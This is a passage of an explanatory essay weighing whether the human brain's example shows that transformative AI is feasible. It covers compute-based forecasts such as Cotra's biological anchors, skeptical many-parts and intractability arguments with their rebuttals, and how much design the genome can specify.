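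Kokotajlo suspected that the real constraint on flight had been the power of engines relative to their weight. He started writing before he had data, then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures on historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, though the Wright brothers' experiments may have determined who flew first. For AI, he thinks the equivalent milestone may be a neural network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

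He adds a reason why the brain would look complicated even if AI were easy. Even if a very simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough, evolution would not have produced one, because the network would have burned ten times the energy and would not have fitted through the birth canal. A longer childhood would also have given animals more chances to be eaten before they could breed. Evolution would have added instincts and clever shortcuts instead. The brain's complexity is therefore about equally likely whether transformative AI is easy or hard, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the difficulty.

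An objection based on a difference between brains and machines can still succeed, but a skeptic must show both that transformative AI needs the property in question and that engineers won't acquire it soon after they can build large enough networks and train them for long enough. Kokotajlo thinks a good case of this kind can be made about learning from little data. Companies and armies change too fast for a manager who needs thousands of attempts to learn anything, and bigger networks, though they learn from less data, may still need more than people do. He wasn't persuaded, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency.

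Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and says he wants to see other cases in which people tried to match something in nature. He picked a case in which the machine arrived on schedule, whereas people who took the Sun as their example are still waiting for fusion power. He also doesn't argue in the essay that size and training time are to AI what engine power was to flight. Byrnes could accept the history of aviation and say that the cortex's learning algorithm is like the wing, which airplanes do have. Someone else could say it is like flapping, and the analogy can't settle which of them is right.

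### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. Measuring the brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but an unknown design by human engineers would use computation in a completely different way.

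Yudkowsky's example is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use electricity very differently. He thinks comparing FLOP would seem just as silly to people if they knew how brains and future AGIs compute. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that needs less computation than the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps in a row. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation.

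Computation differs from energy in that AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers have used more of it, so it is a sensible thing to measure. But this pattern was observed in artificial neural networks, and it doesn't show that there is anything special about the amount of computation the brain uses.

Yudkowsky also objects that errors in such estimates don't cancel out. As knowledge accumulates, the cheapest known way to build a mind keeps getting cheaper, so a calculation based on today's methods will predictably come out too high. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, largely accepts this. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he says Cotra's model is most useful as a soft upper bound. Once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one. He had made the same case in *“Biological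 anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Cotra treated her dates as a rough central estimate because she thought other distortions offset the bias.

An upper bound holds only if the computation-heavy approach would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He mostly expected that the exact design of GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level people imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design had a good chance of working, given plenty of computation and decades of further ideas. Later developments fit Karnofsky's view better, because language models that developed from GPT-3 now write software and prove theorems. They don't quite refute Yudkowsky, since developers changed the training methods along the way.

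Yudkowsky also pointed to a joke known as Platt's Law, that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. Karnofsky replies that the historical pattern is looser, that his own median was forty years away, and that "a few decades" has been a reasonable answer for the last few decades. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Karnofsky would count Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 as extremely good for its kind, even though it would be 15 to 30 years too early. This is a fair defense of Moravec's record, but less of a defense of his reasoning, which ignored the resources needed for training.

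### What developers have spent since 2020

Developers have now used far more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. The figures below for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are approximate, because they are Epoch AI's estimates as relayed by a chatbot and quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026).

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 |
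| A human brain over thirty years | 10^24 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Training GPT-5 (2025) | about 5 × 10^25 |
| Training GPT-4.5 (2025) | more than 10^26 |
| Lifetime anchor with the factor of 1,000 | 10^27 |
| Rough center of Cotra's anchors | 10^35 |
| Evolution anchor | more than 10^40 |

Companies rarely publish such totals. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing since GPT-4.5 at the rate Epoch AI estimates, 3.6 times a year, the largest run in late 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP. But Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, and today's are better. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 10^27 FLOP in 2026 can achieve what would have taken nearly 10^30 FLOP in 2020. By this rough estimate, developers have exceeded the lifetime anchor by a factor of about 1,000, even with the penalty for human engineering,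 but remain short of the center of Cotra's range by a factor of about 100,000.

Today's systems still can't do all of a scientist's work unaided. Unless the effects of existing models are just slow to appear, a lifetime's computation was not enough for ordinary machine learning, and Cotra was right to give the anchor little weight. This doesn't refute Byrnes's version, because nobody has trained the algorithm he has in mind. But it also means that no amount of spending on other algorithms could ever count against his version.

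### Whether the method or its inputs failed

Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes the error mainly to an underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, built in 2023 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the falling price of computation, but they had not accounted for developers training their models for longer. They had also expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Their combined assumptions implied that AI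 developers' effective computation would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times.

Alexander describes the gap from GPT-3 as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in less than 12, by the early 2030s. The full models are more complicated, but Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox entered Epoch AI's numbers.

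Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested instead that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Her adjustment explains only part of the mistake, because using the study's own rate, about 68% a year, would have closed roughly a third of the gap.

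Alexander concludes that the method was basically sound, since correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast that would have looked prescient in 2020. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose brains have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. The critic argues that if the method accepts such a number, its other numbers should not be trusted either. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the dates barely change if only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is kept. This shows that the nematodes barely affected the result, but not that the remaining anchor is right.

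Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's predicted paradigm change has happened. Around 2024, developers found that models do better if they spend more computation working through a problem before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count. His critic thinks it explains much of the recent progress, and points out that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, training computation has become a worse measure of what a model can do, and forecasts based on it alone are less reliable. Yudkowsky still did better than Cotra on the dates. He had argued that AI would probably come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better.

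The corrected forecast of 2030 can't yet be called a success, because Alexander is comparing it with other forecasters' current expectations, which could also be wrong. The model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, partly because, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, it used fixed numbers for uncertain rates of progress. Entering a wide range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

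The biological part of the model turned out to matter less than either side assumed. When effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, a 1,000-fold error in the amount required moves the forecast date by only about three years. So Yudkowsky can be right that the brain is weak evidence of how much computation an unknown design needs, and a forecast based on the brain can still be close if its growth rates are right. Forecasters can also do without the brain. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model, then replaced its biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation AGI would take.

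## The views that the brain's example promises little

Byrnes cites the brain's algorithm as evidence that transformative AI is feasible, and Cotra cites its computing power. Other people accept most of the same biology but draw much weaker conclusions from it. Some deny that intelligence is simple. Others don't much care whether it is, because they think knowing something is possible is little help in building it.

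### Many parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described the mind as a very large number of small processes, which he called agents, each doing a job too simple to count as thinking. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that choose a spot, add a block and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find, grasp and place them, and none of these agents understands what a tower is. "The trick is that there is no trick," Minsky wrote, in a passage Nielsen quotes in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Minsky later cited anatomy as support, noting that the brain has hundreds of distinct regions, built differently from one another, and that many of them take part in different mental activities.

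Nielsen doesn't find this compelling. Comets, planets and stars move in very different ways, yet a single law of gravity explains all their motions, so different brain regions could likewise follow from shared principles. The analogy shows that Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow from the anatomy. But nobody can yet calculate anything about the brain's regions from a shared principle, the way Newton could calculate orbits from his law.

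Evolutionary psychologists expect the mind to have many specialized parts, for a reason that doesn't depend on the brain's anatomy. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, argue that natural selection favored animals that solved particular problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding poison or spotting a cheat, and that each problem has its own measure of success. An all-purpose learner would have to discover by trial which of countless possible actions lead to more surviving descendants, and no individual lives long enough to do that. Steven Pinker popularized this view in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

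Byrnes can accept much of this argument, because the steering subsystem in his theory gives the learner an innate standard of success. But his theory conflicts with the claim that the learning itself works differently for faces, grammar and numbers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the more modest claim that a good learner needs a lot of structure before it starts learning. His example in a 2018 paper was AlphaZero, which DeepMind had presented as learning from a blank slate. Besides the rules of each game, its designers had built in a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves and a network layout suited to boards. Marcus suggested ten things that a mind might need from the start, including notions of objects and of cause and effect, and the difference between a kind of thing and one particular thing of that kind. A list of ten conflicts with a strict blank-slate view but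 fits Nielsen's expectation that intelligence rests on many powerful ideas, so Marcus's view threatens premise 2 less than Minsky's does.

Pinker applied the many-parts view to AI in a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Pinker compared this to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has better suspension too, but an engineer can't learn how engines work from the rating. He thought researchers should study particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, instead of combining them into one quantity. His practical example was driving, which has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output. AI had still not mastered it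 despite enormous investment, and what success there was had come from engineering specific to driving. He argued that anyone who expects machines to surpass people at everything has to allow for a similar effort on every other task.

Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century skeptic who hears that one device will someday play music, keep a calendar, send letters and do hard calculations. The skeptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, and points out how hard even one of them would be. Aaronson says this would have been entirely right as advice to engineers at the start of a century of work, but entirely wrong as an argument that the device made no sense. The example is a good one because the general-purpose computer does rest on a compact idea. But it also took generations of programmers to write the music players and the calendars, so a version of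 the many-parts view is still defensible.

### Tools, content and the complexity brake

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and often since, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a capable mind consists of many useful tools and a great deal of knowledge, and that most progress comes from adding to both. He doubts that any single insight would change everything. In his view, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, much as "wealth" means having many useful things, and there is no more reason to expect a single algorithm for intelligence than for wealth.

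Hanson tried to measure how fast AI was progressing toward human ability. Around 2012 he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He thought it might be quicker to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. The copy would include all the brain's tools and content, and nobody would have to understand any of them. So even someone who firmly believes that intelligence is made of many parts can find the brain's example useful, because the brain could be copied whole.

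Language models make Hanson's estimate of centuries look far too long. A single training method has produced systems that translate, write software and prove theorems, with no separate invention for each. But the method worked only after developers applied it to a large share of everything people have written, which fits his view that intelligence requires a great deal of content.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a large institute to map the brain. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level software would need a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that the study of living things runs into a "complexity brake." Each advance turns up more special cases, which require more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories. They saw no steady curve of improvement in theories of the mind like the one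 in computer chips. They accepted that science must eventually overcome this brake, because the brain is finite and obeys physics, but they didn't expect that to happen by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given for machines to transform civilization.

Kurzweil replied within days. He said Allen was treating every circuit in the brain as a separate design, but that the genome is too small to specify so many designs and much of the brain repeats the same patterns. He also thought that scientists struggling with the next step always underestimate how far repeated doublings will take them. His favorite example is the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced about 1% of the genome after seven years. Critics thought it was failing, but 1% is only seven doublings from 100%, and the project finished on time.

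The genome example helps less than Kurzweil supposes. The sequencers knew how many letters there were and could count the ones they had. Nobody can say whether neuroscience has 1% of a theory of the cortex or 60%, so its progress can't be projected by doubling. His first reply is better, since a brain with fewer separate designs leaves less to explain, but how much less depends on what the genome can specify. Allen and Greaves also thought that software would have to wait for a science of cognition, but language models were built without one. If the complexity brake they described exists, it slows people who want to build a machine on the brain's own principles.

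The mathematician Jack Schwartz gave perhaps the best short statement of the many-parts forecast. Asked for his view at a 1980s debate between believers in AI and skeptics, he said that some of these developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away." There are three scientific Nobels a year, so a field that won all of them would need about 33 years to win one hundred.

### The Sun and the power plant

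The fusion comparison doesn't depend on intelligence being complicated. The Sun shows that fusing hydrogen releases energy, and physicists have known roughly how since Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s. People set off a fusion bomb in 1952, and in 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in. There is still no commercial fusion plant. An engineer in 1940 could not have told from the Sun's example and Bethe's work whether fusion power would take twenty years or two hundred.

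The details make the comparison worse for optimists. The Sun proves that fusion is possible, but it is a poor model for a power plant. Its core produces about as much heat per cubic meter as a compost heap, and it shines only because it is enormous. Its gravity holds the fuel together, which engineers cannot imitate, so they had to invent another method. Reactors on Earth use magnets or lasers instead and run about ten times hotter.

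The brain is a better model in this respect. It is small, runs on food, and doesn't depend on anything as hard to reproduce as the Sun's gravity. If what matters about it is a computation, a chip can do the same computation, whereas no material can substitute for the Sun's mass. But physicists worked out the Sun's reactions about a decade before the first serious reactor programs began, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable to Bethe's equations for the cortex. An existence proof is more promising when engineers can recreate the conditions that make the natural example work, which seems possible for the brain. It is more promising still when they know what those conditions are, and for the brain they seem to know little.

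Pinker adds that possible machines sometimes go unbuilt because nobody wants them enough. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which no law of physics forbids. He asks why it would make economic sense to duplicate an entire human when it is hard enough to make a tool that does one thing well. This objection was weak even in 2022. A nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner would be worth about as much as an ordinary one, but a machine that could do most jobs for what human workers cost would be worth a large fraction of the world's wages.

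A stronger worry is that neuroscience is an old field, so its slow progress can't be blamed on youth. According to Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, neuroscientists have looked for reliable links between brain measurements and behavior for nearly two centuries and have found conspicuously few. Ozkirli suspects that this is normal, and that complexity may make some of these links impossible to find. Byrnes's distinction between what a circuit does and how its neurons do it may get around this problem, but neuroscientists don't agree on what the cortex does either. If language models stopped improving next year, well short of transformative AI, the record of neuroscience would give little reason to expect the brain's algorithm to be found within a decade.

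The usual reply is that neuroscience's two-century record of failure is misleading, because nobody could have tested the right theory until recently, perhaps only in the last few years. A learning algorithm may do nothing impressive until it has roughly a child's amount of experience and a brain's amount of hardware. A neuroscientist who had guessed the cortex's algorithm in 1990 could have run only a toy version, which would have looked no more impressive than other toy models. The thirty years of brain computation that Cotra priced at about $10 million in 2019 cost closer to $1 million by 2025. Money for mapping the brain is also recent. The United States began its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, and researchers published the first full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024.

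This reply works less well for Byrnes, who thinks the brain's algorithm needs very little computation, than for someone who thinks it needs a lot. Twenty years of training on his one graphics card comes to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 2013 could have done in under three weeks. Few people could have booked that machine, and fewer could have used it to try one design after another. Still, the less computation the algorithm needs, the longer people have had machines that could run it, and the more their failure suggests that it is hard to find.

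### The intractability theorem

Some skeptics go further and say that the search can't succeed in any reasonable time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and a philosopher, make the most formal case in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept the claim that skeptics most often dispute, that human thought is a form of computation, but deny that anyone can feasibly recreate it. They open their overview with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's observation that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

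Their argument uses complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if some method always solves it within n^c steps, where n is the number of bits in the input and c is a fixed number. If the time doubles with each extra bit, an input of 300 bits, or about forty typed characters, takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

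Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples from a distribution D as time allows, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks humanly appropriate behavior more often than chance.

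The standard for success is very low. If every situation calls for a yes or a no and takes 1,000 bits to describe, a program that is right 50.0001% of the time could be good enough. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program reliably. A small chance of success is enough, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable by linking it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be hard. The solver gets a source of examples, each a string of bits labeled yes or no, and a guarantee that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which case holds. Hirahara proved that no fast method can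 do this in general, given standard assumptions, even though the two cases are very different.

The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if they were situations and human behavior.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck.
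4. If the best program beats chance, a good predictor exists, so the answer is "perfect." If none does, the answer is "chance."

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that the performance of AI systems can't scale up to situations of human complexity, and that any system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them in reasonable time, they would have a fast method for the whole. As *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out, they do not conclude that cognition is beyond computation.

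### Which distribution?

The problem is in step 2. Perfect-vs-Chance can involve any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly, including ones that look like noise to anyone without the key. Ingenia needs to learn only from human behavior. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses the same letter, D, for both sources of examples. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on Hirahara's puzzles, in which case there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

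Human behavior is full of structure. A record of people's chess moves obeys the rules of chess, and a photograph has regularities that random dots lack. The proof uses none of this structure, so Guerzhoy can substitute other tasks for human behavior. If "human behavior" becomes "labels for the pictures in ImageNet," a standard test of image recognition, the same steps prove that nobody can learn to label the pictures, though computers have done so since 2012. The same steps would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is, on average, darker or brighter than medium gray.

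The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable. Computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s, and it doesn't rule out learning any particular pattern. Scheduling and circuit-checking problems are also often hard in the worst case, but companies solve very large ones every day because the cases they meet are easier than the worst case.

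Guerzhoy considers how defenders of the proof might repair it. They could argue that human behavior contains unlearnable patterns, since people can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption. But people have small working memories and carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and learning gets much easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave the steps out, the task becomes one that nobody cares about, like predicting a coded message without the codebook. A better repair would describe human behavior mathematically and prove that it is as hard to learn as Hirahara's puzzles, but nobody has such a description. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof doesn't show human-like AI to be infeasible, not that such AI is feasible.

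Van Rooij and colleagues have a better case against people who call AGI inevitable. Someone who guarantees success without knowing the structure of human behavior needs a method that works whatever that structure turns out to be, and the theorem rules out such a method. But few engineers need a guarantee, because they can try a method and see whether it happens to suit the world.

*10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern fully general, deterministic methods as problems grow without limit. This is only half right here, because the theorem covers methods that use chance and requires very little accuracy, so allowing randomness or frequent errors does not avoid it. The theorem's real weakness is that it requires methods to be fully general.

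Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a reply based on evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If physical processes can't tractably produce such creatures, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This reply is less decisive than it looks, because evolution never had to match a target set in advance. It produced some kind of mind that people later called human, whereas Ingenia has to match a target that already exists.

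But anyone who wants transformative AI is in evolution's position rather than Ingenia's, because doing science or running a company doesn't require behaving as a person would. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without imitating them. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition, but their formal definition measures only likeness. Since 2024 language models have begun to prove open conjectures. The theorem's defenders can reply that these systems are unlike people, and they may be right, but then the theorem is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* similarly argues that stressing the difference from human thought can lead people to underestimate the machines. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* complains that AI research has a history of mistaking its artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds,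 and that complaint still stands.

One lesson for the simple-core view still holds after the rebuttal, which is that a short algorithm can exist without being findable. In half of the Perfect-vs-Chance cases, a short, efficient program explains everything, but a searcher who has only examples can't find it in reasonable time. Premise 3 therefore needs its own support. Researchers looking for the brain's algorithm, however, can look inside the brain as well as at examples of its behavior.

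### Denying that the brain computes

A few critics reject an earlier step in the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that an ordinary computer can do what it does. He therefore rejects premise 2, since in his view the brain runs no algorithm of the usual kind, simple or complicated. His argument relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements and so can't be following rules of that sort. As Guerzhoy notes, he allows that the brain may compute in some other sense that no standard computer could match.

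Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny premise 3. They hold that the brain is a kind of complex system that no mathematics can model perfectly, so nobody can write down what it does. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they have shown this only for current mathematics, and that an intelligent machine may not need a perfect model of the brain.

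## How much the genome and recent evolution can specify

If the brain runs an algorithm, people inherit it, so it has to fit in the genome along with the instructions for the rest of the body. This limit, called the genome bound, is one of the few parts of the argument that anyone can check with arithmetic.

### From base pairs to synapses

The human genome's roughly 3.1 billion base pairs can hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most of the sequence probably does nothing that matters. Where a base does matter, mutations tend to harm their carriers and die out, so the base stays the same across species. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a comparison of 240 mammals that found at least 332 million human bases under this kind of constraint, or 11.6% of the total. An earlier estimate was 8.2%. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional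 noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses differences among living people to estimate that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. The 332 million bases can hold at most 83 megabytes, which must include the instructions for the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

A list of the brain's connections would be far too long for the genome to hold. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of each of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even at one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* considers implausibly low, the list would be 16,000 times too long. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, however, could hold a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability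 through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this table takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits.

The relevant measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A short program can print the first billion digits of pi, even though they look random, whereas a billion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. A short rule can also specify a large amount of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. Since the genome can't list the brain's wiring, the wiring must come from compact rules, learning, or both, with many details left to chance.

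The bound applies to the learning algorithm a person inherits, not to what the person later learns. It is only an upper limit, so the algorithm might take up a few kilobytes or tens of megabytes. Even a short program can take very long to run or be very hard to find.

### Kurzweil and Myers

Kurzweil made a well-known version of this argument in 2010. He put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and converted the result into about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called this nonsense. He wrote that "the genome is not the program; it's the data," and that the program is the growth of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. By Kurzweil's arithmetic it comes to about 12 bytes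 of code, but its effect on a cell depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover that effect by experiment.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed working out the brain from the genome and had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design is less complex than people assume. The two men therefore agreed, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out, that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it.

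They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity. Myers (2010) argued in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that it doesn't, because a small seed can start a process in which later interactions keep adding information. He compared estimating the brain's complexity from the genome to counting the transistors in an Intel processor to estimate how much information it takes to create Microsoft Word.

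The processor is a poor example for Myers's purpose. Word contains more information than the chip because programmers wrote it and somebody installed it. The brain's equivalent of that added information is experience, which an AI would also get. Interactions among cells, by contrast, can make the brain look much more intricate, but if they follow from the genome and the laws of chemistry, they don't lengthen its shortest description, just as printing more digits of pi doesn't lengthen the program that computes them. Myers would be right if the egg or the womb supplied a great deal of additional design information, but he didn't show that either does.

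Myers also pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. He may well be right that a cortex of identical neurons wouldn't work. But the differences then have to come from chance or experience, and a programmer can imitate chance with a random number generator.

### Growth and decoding

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger accepts that DNA encodes a compact set of rules, but he thinks people underestimate what it takes to carry them out. He argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, according to the publisher's summary, that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, with no shortcut. Some very simple rules behave this way. In Rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next color depends only on its current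 color and those of its two neighbors. Eight bits specify the rule, but nobody knows a general way to predict a distant row without working through most of the steps before it.

Description length doesn't measure the time and energy that growth takes, so Hiesinger's point is a useful correction for anyone who assumes that a brain specified in 25 megabytes would be quick to produce. It doesn't show that engineers have to grow a brain. Training an artificial network also takes time and energy, and engineers don't need to end up with the same network that human growth produces. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), Hiesinger contrasts brains, which combine genetically guided growth with learning, with artificial networks, which start out random and only learn, but he hasn't yet shown that learning can't replace growth.

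*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the middle of an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. After training on pictures of horses, the network can describe a horse in a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, can turn such numbers into pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, DNA holds the numbers, and the growing embryo is the decoder. The numbers needn't correspond to legs or ears, just as stretches of DNA influence development together and most traits depend on many of them. The paper offers this as a more detailed alternative to the usual metaphors of a blueprint and a computer program, because a genome has neither a separate part for each part of the body nor explicit steps in a set order.

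Mitchell and Cheney agree that the genome is too small to specify the position and type of every cell. But their analogy suggests a possible flaw in the genome bound. A decoder may contain millions of learned numbers, so counting only the few in the narrow layer would badly underestimate the information needed to draw a horse. If the cell is a decoder that also holds a lot of information, the genome is only part of the design.

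Byrnes answers that the genome itself specifies the machinery of the cell and the womb, so a count of the genome already includes it. He thinks the epigenome, the chemical marks that affect which genes are active, adds much less. He seems right about the machinery, because genes encode the proteins that read genes, but his answer doesn't fully account for chemistry. A gene specifies a protein as a string of amino acids, and physics folds the string into a working shape without any additional DNA. A programmer would have to code the same function without that folding, which might take more code than the gene contains, or much less if the function is easy to write directly. Megabytes of DNA therefore don't convert into megabytes of software at a fixed rate, and Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines is a loose guess.

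### Whether tens of megabytes is simple

A million lines of code is not a huge amount by engineering standards. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than thirty million. But the genome is harder to understand than the kernel, whose programmers knew what each part was for and left comments, because it has no comments and its parts did not have to evolve to be separate. Ponting notes that researchers can pinpoint about 101 million of the constrained bases individually, and that half of those lie outside the protein-coding sequence and have no known function. That half includes more than 400,000 short stretches, typically about 20 bases long.

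Believers in a simple core can reply that most of this has nothing to do with learning, since much of it serves other organs and much of the brain's share must go to things like vomiting and breathing. That is plausible, but the genome's size doesn't establish it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, claims only that the brain's training algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes. A 20-megabyte design would meet that bound and still be too complex for any one person to understand. The genome bound makes premise 2 possible but not likely, so Byrnes still needs his rocket-engineering argument or the uniformity of the cortex to show that the algorithm would fit on a few pages.

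### What evolution can store in advance

People also draw opposite conclusions from the gap between the genome and the wiring. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that the genome has room only for the brain's architecture, its training algorithm and some basic instincts, so the brain must learn its detailed settings during life. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behavior isn't the result of clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse fostered by the other species still digs like its biological parents.

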